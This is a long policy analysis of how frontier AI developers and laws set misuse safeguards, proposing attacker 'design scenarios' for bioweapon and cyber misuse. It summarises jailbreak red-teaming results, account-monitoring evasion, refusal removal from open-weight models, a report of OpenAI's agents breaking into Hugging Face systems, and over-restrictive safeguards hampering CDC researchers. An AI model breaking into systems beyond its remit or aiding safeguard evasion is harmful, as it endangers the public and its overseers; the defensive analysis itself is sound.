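| Harm | A chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | A weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Known biological or chemical threats | Attacks on well-defended systems |
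| What counts as enough | A "strong argument" that catastrophe does not become significantly more likely | The same | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |

### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

Anthropic's model reports call the threshold for known weapons CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2. For models that cross CB-1, the company promises to keep its current protections or better ones. These protections include filters at least as robust as the first ones it built for this purpose, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security controls. The filter standard is a clear minimum, because a tester could compare a new filter with the old one. But it is based on what Anthropic had already built, and attackers may have improved since then.

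Anthropic also recommends a more ambitious standard for the whole industry. Under this standard, developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model. The safeguards should be hard to evade "reliably" and "sustainably", so they could still meet the standard if an attacker occasionally got past them. That seems reasonable if the attacker is a novice who needs help with many steps. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for CB-1 but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

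For CB-2, the recommended standard is much higher. Even a well-funded team with specialists should be unlikely to evade the safeguards reliably, and security should be roughly at RAND's fourth level. Anthropic does not commit to this standard. It promises protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, although the attacker is far more capable, and applies them to a wider range of uses. It also says it will identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them.

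Anthropic has also changed which attackers its security must stop. Until May 2025, the only insiders its standard excluded from this requirement were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. But a single employee who stole the model could publish it, and large numbers of people would then have it without safeguards.

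Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, testers were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, measured in the computing power used for training, between the model they tested and the capability threshold. The company dropped that figure in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to set a precise buffer. Anthropic (2026) also discloses in its record of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. The current policy contains no replacement figure.

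### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level, and also during development if a model reaches its Critical level. In 2025, it had not yet specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and its framework required it to halt further development until it had.

The rule became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating and stated that the company's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face,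 a platform for sharing AI models, and had then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it confirmed the rating.

Whether that counts as halting development depends on when the rule applies. If it applies as soon as the company suspects a model is Critical, OpenAI probably did too much work in August. If it applies only after a formal finding, OpenAI could finish the safeguards before making that finding and never have to halt. A regulator writing a similar rule should specify when it applies.

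OpenAI's September announcement comes close to setting a safeguard requirement. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets. They must also detect and contain unauthorised harmful actions by the model. OpenAI does not say how skilled or patient the malicious actors are, or how often they could succeed without breaching the requirement.

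It does report that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to evade its rules on cyber assistance, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, or by about four-fifths. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. In practice an attacker would also have to get past filters and account monitoring, so this calculation understates the protection. An outsider cannot tell from the refusal rate how large the understatement is, or whether 91.5 per cent counted as a pass.

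OpenAI has relied heavily on vetted access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, but at launch only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to selected customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. Defenders need to find such flaws before attackers do, so a requirement that blocked this ability for everyone would also make their work harder.

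In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, supports the general direction of the misuse safeguards but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The post expresses little worry about misuse of models that a company can withdraw, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happened. Such early warning is more plausible for cyber attacks, which happen often, than for biological attacks, where the first one anyone notices might already be catastrophic.

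### Starting from capabilities or from scenarios

Google DeepMind's framework also starts from capabilities. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce that risk. In its 2025 framework, Meta instead started with a list of catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them, then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" anyone to carry out one of those scenarios. This approach is closer to how engineers choose a design scenario.

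OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it decided which dangers to track. It tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and identify a plausible route from it to severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools available in 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI therefore begins with some idea of an attack, even though its thresholds describe what a model can do.

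Developers can easily forget the scenario after that. Suppose a company sets a threshold because it is worried about a novice who makes hundreds of requests over several months. When a model crosses the threshold, the company installs filters and tests them with single requests. It has followed its rule but never tested whether account monitoring would detect the novice. Keeping the scenario would have required that test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for doing so are still immature.

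A company that starts from scenarios can overlook one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### What the laws add

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. Signatories define levels of risk mainly by what their models can do, and must allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. But they choose the levels and the size of the margin themselves.

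California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law lets each company decide how strong its safeguards should be, so a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. The maximum fine is also small compared with what a leading developer could lose by delaying a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also builds on company frameworks.

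Legal and voluntary rules can define catastrophe very differently. An attack that killed 200 people would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles its legal duties in separate documents. A developer could therefore satisfy its voluntary policy with safeguards that did little to prevent an attack of that size.

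Anthropic has also been lobbying for a federal law. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, based on Politico's reporting, describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, an AI-enabled cyber attack or a developer's loss of control over its AI. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would examine each company periodically and would have 72 hours to report an impending danger. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other agency could order a release stopped.

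Nearly any powerful model carries some risk of killing more than 50 people, so the judge would have to decide how much risk was too much, probably without a reliable estimate. A design scenario would let the judge decide something easier, such as whether a specified attacker had defeated the safeguards in testing. The draft would also let a company pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence, though this may be hard to prove.

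### What outside evaluators found missing

The authors of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who work at SaferAI, examined the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025.

Each company was scored against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve considerably by adopting what other companies already do.

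Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Under the evaluators' standard, a company should state the probability and severity of harm it would tolerate, pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection, and explain why that pairing keeps the risk tolerable. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of laboratory skills, the filters might have to stop a certain share of attacks.

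Independent checks were also rare. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. These gaps are harder to excuse than the lack of probability estimates, because a company can appoint an auditor without knowing how likely an attack is.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also depend on the evaluators' judgment and on criteria that some of the evaluators had proposed earlier. A company that thinks nobody can estimate the probability of an attack would object to losing marks for not stating a tolerable probability. The evaluation was done before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

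### Why companies keep the wording flexible

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards the model will then need. It used to list the controls for future capability levels but came to think such lists were too rigid. It now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

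Anthropic's own experience gives this some support, because following its policy exactly could have meant using worse tests. In the policy's first year, Anthropic replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy with others it considered better, and then had to report that it might have broken its own rules. It also finished one round of tests three days late because it was improving them.

Critics reply that flexible wording makes a company's decisions hard to predict and its promises hard to check. The SaferAI evaluators found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. The evaluators accept that discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.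 It thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

A company could partly satisfy both sides by specifying the assumed attacker and the pass mark in advance, while leaving its engineers free to choose the safeguards and improve the tests. The American reactor rule roughly does this by setting a maximum temperature for the fuel cladding but letting designers choose how to cool it. Letting a company change the pass mark is harder to justify, because it could then decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

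### The same attack through another model

A developer can fully meet its own requirement and still leave the attack possible, because the attacker can use another developer's model. Many developers therefore look at marginal risk. In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success using older tools and a 10 per cent chance using a capable model without safeguards. Two companies offer such models.

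| Models available without safeguards | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| One company's | 1 |
| Both companies' | 1 |

Together, the two models raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 1. But each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to the risk, because the attackers would otherwise use the other company's model. If each company relies on its marginal risk, neither installs safeguards, and nobody is responsible for the increase of 0.9.

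A fixed baseline avoids this result. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release does not change either comparison. But these baselines determine only whether a model counts as dangerous, and companies may still consider their competitors when they decide how to respond.

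Models with published weights are the hardest to safeguard, because anyone can download one and the developer cannot recall it. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that someone can train away such a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars at most. Often they don't need to, because about 15,000 models with their refusals already removed are available on Hugging Face.

In a study that Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, Casper and his co-authors expect a very large incident to come from either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded commercial one. Casper estimates that open-weight models stay about six months behind the best closed ones, and thinks one might match GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking abilities by about Christmas. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek repeatedly came close to catching up after the leading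 closed models had pulled ahead.

The six-month figure describes general ability. The gap may be different for a particular weapon, and Casper is less certain about it for biological and chemical weapons. But if he is roughly right, an attacker who fails against a well-defended closed model this year may succeed next year with a free one. In that case, strong safeguards on the closed model would have delayed the attack but not prevented it.

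A six-month delay can be very useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use it to find and repair the flaws that the next published model would help attackers exploit. A delay is probably less useful against biological attacks, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders may take longer. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data could make published models less useful to an attacker, as it could with stolen models.

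### Whether competitors should change the requirement

Anthropic's policy now explicitly depends on what competitors do. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed that implication and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

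Anthropic's earlier promise had exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 revision therefore mainly changed where Anthropic starts. It used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others did not match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

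Those conditional promises to delay apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. For other models, Anthropic will try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay a release to do so. If Anthropic relies on a marginal-risk argument while the industry's total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve any decision in which this argument plays a major part.

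Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. The old promise to pause also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. But they still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

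The argument from competition is much stronger for some safeguards than for others. A company that pauses development, or adopts security that could stop a leading state, may lose its position. A filter for biological requests uses some computing power and annoys some customers, but a company can install one whatever its competitors do. Anthropic seems to accept this distinction, since it keeps its existing protections against known weapons unconditionally. A competitor's carelessness is a poor reason to omit a safeguard with such small drawbacks, particularly if attackers would need months to find an equally capable model elsewhere.

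Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's own reasoning supports stronger regulation for the expensive safeguards, and that its lobbying seemed to fall short of this. They wrote before reports of the draft federal bill. A government power to block releases would matter most for models with published weights, because a court order after publication could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

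## How to write a design scenario for AI misuse

Companies and legislatures have mostly left the attacker and the pass mark vague, but a developer could specify both on a single page. In its principles for evaluating safeguards, the AI Security Institute suggests that a developer first state its requirement, then list its safeguards, gather evidence that they are good enough, and plan how to reassess them after release. The developer then decides whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirement. The order matters because a developer that tested first could write a requirement its safeguards had already met.

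The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer, and the Institute leaves the choice of attacker to them. The following specification is an example for one kind of attack, in which a small group uses a public AI service to help make a biological weapon. The numbers are hypothetical, and specialists would have to set the real ones.

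| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Four people without specialist training |
| Resources | $100,000, six months and 40 accounts |
| Access | The public service |
| Likelihood | Not estimated; the attempt happens |
| Knowledge | Every published way to defeat the safeguards |
| Assumed failure | Any one layer of safeguards |
| Acceptance criterion | No more useful help on the critical steps than a similar group gets without the model |
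| Margin | Testers have three times the attackers' hours and accounts |
| Check beyond the design case | One of the four is an expert biologist |
| Reasons to revise | A new model, a new published technique or a real incident |

### The attackers and what they have

The group has four members because several people can split suspicious requests across their accounts, which makes them harder to detect than one person. The members have no specialist training because developers already think their models might help such people. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. The model did not cross Anthropic's threshold for helping experts with new ones.

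Clymer and colleagues assumed a lone novice with less than $30,000. Four people with $25,000 each stay within that limit individually and have $100,000 in total. They have six months because untrained people would need time for practical work. If two of them each spend a day a week trying to get past the safeguards, they will spend about 400 hours on it over the six months.

The number of accounts in the scenario should be calculated from the attacker's budget. Suppose the developer's testers find that it costs an attacker $500 to get an account past the identity checks. A group that spends a fifth of its $100,000 budget on accounts can buy 40. If monitoring closes each account after an average of 20 suspicious requests, the group can make about 800 such requests. Stricter identity checks that raised the price to $2,000 would cut this to 10 accounts and 200 requests, so the developer gets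 credit for improving the checks.

The group uses the public service like any other customer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms and to different classes of customer. It recommends judging each version separately. Of the versions the group could buy, testers should use the one with the weakest safeguards.

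The attackers in a design scenario should be credible, even though nobody has to estimate how likely the attempt is. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants, who used at least five companies' AI tools for purposes that included designing explosive devices. These cases show that people with violent aims use public AI services and that a group may try several, but not how often anyone will attempt a biological attack.

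Evidence from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, supports the assumption that untrained people know every published evasion method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that anyone could collect the components of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. The scenario should also assume that the group has any method for sale that it could afford. Clymer and colleagues give their testers the same budget for buying such methods as the attackers have, and have the developer buy any that a novice might be able to pay for.

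The last assumption about conditions is that one layer of safeguards has failed. The Institute distinguishes safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful answers, those that keep a user off the system, and those that keep the other two effective over time. Developers may forget to consider a failure of the third kind. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case trains its models against newly discovered evasion methods every 24 hours. If that process failed unnoticed, a method the group found in its first week might work for the full six months.

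### What counts as withstanding the attack

The critical steps are those where untrained people are most likely to fail, so help with them makes the most difference. Biosecurity specialists would choose these steps in private and write harmless tasks of similar difficulty for the test.

A comparison group attempts the same tasks without the model, so that the developer doesn't fail for providing what anyone could find in a textbook. Its members should have internet access but no recent AI model. If they could use a competitor's model, the developer might pass only because that model was poorly protected.

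The AI Security Institute has already run a comparison of this kind. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model group would have. A developer could repeat the experiment with its safeguards switched on to see whether the difference disappears.

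Showing that a difference has disappeared is harder than showing that it exists. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and still could not rule out that AI more than doubled success on a typical task. The acceptance criterion therefore needs a numerical limit, such as a success rate no more than 1.25 times the comparison group's, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the two groups did equally well, the developer would need about 150 people in each group to show this if half of them succeeded at the step, and about 600 in each if only a fifth did.

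Most developers would not run a trial that large for every model, but they could start with a cheaper test. Red-teamers try to extract help with the critical steps, and specialists compare each answer with the best one the comparison group found, without knowing which is which. If the red-teamers obtain nothing better, there is little reason to run the full trial. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers submit as many answers as they like and learn the score of each. This makes the test harsher than reality, because a real novice might waste weeks on a wrong answer.

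A model that refused every biology question would pass, so the specification also needs a limit on how many legitimate requests the safeguards may block. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. GovAI's report recommends that developers publish the share of harmless requests that their safeguards block.

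### The margin and the expert

Three times the attackers' effort is 1,200 hours and 120 accounts. Both figures have to rise together, because testers with 1,200 hours but only 40 accounts might run out of accounts before they could use the extra hours.

The margin allows for thousands of users, who might find something a few professional testers missed. The testers are more skilled than the attackers, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a new evasion method. But the developer shouldn't count on that advantage, because a novice can copy a method once an expert has published it.

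Six testers could work 1,200 hours in five weeks, but they might lose interest long before then. The developer in the safety case drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. It also avoids training its safeguards on the testers' attacks, except in routine updates, because the safeguards might become good at stopping only those testers.

The developer then repeats the test with an expert biologist in the group. The expert knows which details are missing and may need only ten answers, while the novices needed hundreds. If the monitoring closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the expert can finish before reaching that limit.

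The criterion for this case can be less demanding. The developer might have to detect the group and close its accounts before it gets help with more than one critical step. If monitoring is too slow for that, the developer could restrict the most sensitive subjects to vetted users, so that the model would refuse an unvetted expert's requests on those subjects from the first one.

### What a run of failures proves

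Red-teamers need about 300 failed attempts in a row to support a claim that no more than one in 100 succeeds. That figure comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is approximately

p = 3/n

This is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

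The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. FAR.AI's work on four leading models shows how much this matters. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how researchers collected more than 60 published attack techniques, built software to combine them, and ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations against each model. An attack counted as a success if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

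| Model | Successes in 1,000 random attacks | Successes in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

On Grok, about 6 per cent of the random attacks succeeded, compared with 77 per cent of the expert-guided ones. Someone who ran only the random attacks and analysed the results perfectly could still have underestimated the experts' success rate by a factor of 12.

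For the two models that withstood every attack tested, the rule of three gives upper limits on the success rate of 0.3 per cent for random attacks and 0.6 per cent for expert-guided ones. Even those limits may be too low, because combinations of the same 60 techniques are not fully independent. A real attacker also searches for an attack that works, rather than drawing at random from FAR.AI's collection, and needs to find only one. FAR.AI, which deliberately held some attacks back, says its result is "not a certificate of safety".

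Independent trials are even harder to obtain for the design scenario. If one tester tries 300 variations of a single idea, the evidence is closer to one independent trial than to 300. The scenario describes a six-month campaign by four people, so an independent trial would be another whole campaign by a different team. If ten teams ran such campaigns and all failed, the chance of success for the next team could still be as high as 26 per cent. The developer could truthfully say that its safeguards had withstood the specified attack ten times, but not that such attacks almost never succeed.

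### How existing safeguards have performed

By late 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. It also reported progress against biological misuse, where an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's protections and more than seven hours to defeat those of a system released six months later. The improvement was uneven, and protections against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to defeat. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so more capable models were not reliably better protected.

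Other tests have found weaknesses. The Institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Indian Express. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI's own tests had reportedly shown by 2024 that extended questioning could draw out increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

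These results are hard to compare because the testers sought different things from different systems. Developers' own figures do not help much, since FAR.AI finds that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI did this when it reported how often Astra refused attempts to evade its rules. Outsiders could compare companies if developers reported the hours and accounts that testers needed to get help with the same critical steps.

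If a developer discovered and blocked each new method within a day, and an expert could always find another in seven hours, the testers would find about 170 methods in 1,200 hours and could use each for up to a day. Later methods would probably take longer to find, and account bans would slow the testers down, but a system like the better one in the Institute's comparison would probably still fail.

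That is not a reason to lower the pass mark to whatever current filters can achieve. The developer could instead limit the sensitive subjects to vetted users or leave hazardous material out of the training data. The AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that removing such data worked well for open-weight protein models, though further training might restore the missing abilities. That weakness should matter less for a public service that does not let customers retrain the model.

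### If the attacker is a well-funded organisation

People who work on biological risks often mention Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995. The Irish Times reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. A scenario for an organisation with similar aims and more money might change the specification as follows.

| Field | Small untrained group | Well-funded organisation |
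|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Four people without specialist training | Thirty people, including biologists and professional hackers |
| Money and time | $100,000 and six months | $10 million and three years |
| Access | Ordinary accounts | Ordinary and vetted accounts, help from an insider, possibly stolen weights |
| Comparison group | Untrained people with the internet | Specialists with the internet and a laboratory |
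| Margin | Three times the hours and accounts | Testers know how the safeguards work |

The rest stays the same. The attempt still happens, the attackers know every published method, and one layer has failed.

Limits on accounts become much less useful. If the organisation spent a fifth of its money on accounts at $500 each, it could buy 4,000 and make 80,000 suspicious requests. Monitoring would have to link the many accounts belonging to the same customer. Even then, the organisation's biologists might need so few answers that their requests never looked suspicious.

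Vetting is also less reliable, because a recruited scientist or a front company can pass an identity check with genuine documents. GovAI's report recommends additional oversight wherever vetted users face weaker restrictions. Here, that might mean checking whether their requests match their stated research. The developer would also need controls on its own staff and a separate scenario for theft of the weights, which no filter can prevent.

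The acceptance criterion becomes harder to test. Specialists are scarce, and many of them can complete the steps without AI, so any difference the model makes will be smaller and take a larger trial to detect. A panel of experts might have to judge whether the model's answers would save a team of specialists significant time. Most developers also cannot pay for three times the effort of a $10 million organisation. They can instead give the testers the design of the filters and monitoring, which saves the testers much of the work that outsiders would have to do.

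Companies' own descriptions of stronger attackers are too loose for a design scenario. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors", neither of which is specific enough for a tester to work out a budget.

Developers don't control all the necessary protections. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI. It recommends combining limits on access with screening of the materials a weapon requires, detection of misuse, and deterrence. A developer can limit access and look for misuse, but it can't screen orders placed with other companies. The specification should list the parts of the attack that others must stop, and who must stop them.

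### When to revise the scenario

A new model is the most obvious reason to revise a scenario, because it may help with steps that nobody thought to protect. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the Institute spent five months preparing its hardest simulated cyber attack, then reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved it. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours. The test measured capability with the safeguards switched off, but a developer's list of critical steps could become outdated just as fast.

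New evasion methods matter even if the model has not changed. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer whose testers had worked only by hand would have had to test again. Developers may also learn of new methods late. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover a weakness have no safe and reliable way to report it. A developer that relies on revising its scenario therefore needs to give researchers a way to do so.

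A real incident might show how many people took part, how many accounts they opened and what they asked for, which would be better evidence than the guesses in the original specification. AISI points out that steps on the route to harm that don't involve AI may also become easier, for instance if laboratory equipment gets cheaper. Reviewing the specification every six months would catch such gradual changes. Nuclear regulators similarly hold regular reviews of intelligence about attackers.

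If a new method lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, the developer should restrict access to the sensitive subjects immediately and rewrite the scenario afterwards. Clymer and colleagues allow a month to correct a failing safeguard, but say this would be too slow in such a case.

### Who should choose the scenario, and how much to publish

The developer knows its safeguards best, but it would save money by assuming a weaker attacker. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, who created the UK's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, told The New York Times. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Intelligence agencies may know what real groups have tried, which a company can only guess.

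Governments have conflicting interests too. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant both to speed up medical research and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that it will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a lab would have the expertise to write a design scenario, but up to two-thirds of its money would come from companies that the scenario might prevent from releasing a model.

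It would be better to divide the work. Government specialists and independent scientists could specify the attacker, the critical steps and the pass mark. The developer would choose the safeguards, and an outside team would test them. Scientists who use the models should help set the limit on how many legitimate requests the safeguards may block, since they would lose the most if that limit were too high.

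The Institute sees value in developers sharing their justification with outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive parts removed. The public version could include the attackers' training, budget and time, along with the acceptance criterion, margin, date and result. Readers would then notice if a company passed its next test by cutting the attackers' budget from $100,000 to $20,000.

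The critical steps, the test requests and any evasion method that still works should stay secret. So should the number of suspicious requests that closes an account, because an attacker who knew it was 20 would stop at 19. Testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as attackers could learn, so the developer must also give them whatever it publishes. The public would have to rely on a reviewer with security clearance to check the secret parts and could learn from that reviewer whether the test used the attacker described in the public version.

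## Risk-based and scenario-based rules compared

Writing a design scenario means choosing an attacker, a pass mark and a margin, and a critic could reasonably ask whether estimating the risk would be any harder. Several industries have tried both risk-based and scenario-based rules, sometimes on the same plant. Their experience helps answer five questions: whether different analysts reach the same answer, whether anyone can check compliance, whether the rule covers events that nobody listed, whether its cost stays in proportion to the danger, and how easily a company can manipulate the result.

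### Whether analysts agree

European law requires planners to consider major accidents when they decide what people may build near a chemical plant. In 2002, French planners based safety distances on fixed accident scenarios. For ammonia, they calculated the distance at which half an hour's exposure to the gas would kill 1 per cent of people. Dutch planners used calculated risk. A new plant could not expose a neighbour to more than a one in a million chance of death a year. Under a separate limit, accidents that killed ten people could happen no more than once in 100,000 years on average, and accidents that killed 100 no more than once in 10 million years.

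Fixed scenarios ought to give more consistent answers, because analysts don't have to estimate how often the accident happens. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports an exercise that can be used to check this. Between 1998 and 2001, seven expert teams from six European countries analysed the same ammonia store. They worked from the same documents, visited the site and agreed on 11 accidents to study.

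| Result | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the link between a truck and its unloading arm breaks | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 14,000 |
| Lethal distance if a pressurised tank ruptures | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| Lethal distance if the refrigerated tank ruptures | 250 m | 4,755 m | 19 |
| Distance at which the yearly risk of death falls to one in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
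| Distance at which it falls to one in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |

The teams disagreed most about frequencies. Their first estimates for the same accident differed by a factor of up to 10,000, partly because some had assumed 10 metres of pipe and others 1,000. After they agreed on such details, most of the gaps shrank to a factor of 100 or less. The gap for the truck's unloading arm stayed larger because one team had added its own guesses about faulty connections and trucks that moved too soon.

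But the fixed scenarios did not produce agreement either. Depending on which team a planner relied on, homes could have been kept 570 metres or 3,800 metres from the pressurised tanks. The distance for a one-in-a-million risk varied much less, perhaps because it combines many accidents and some of the errors cancel out.

Much of the disagreement about the refrigerated tank arose because teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed damage to 40 per cent of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise.

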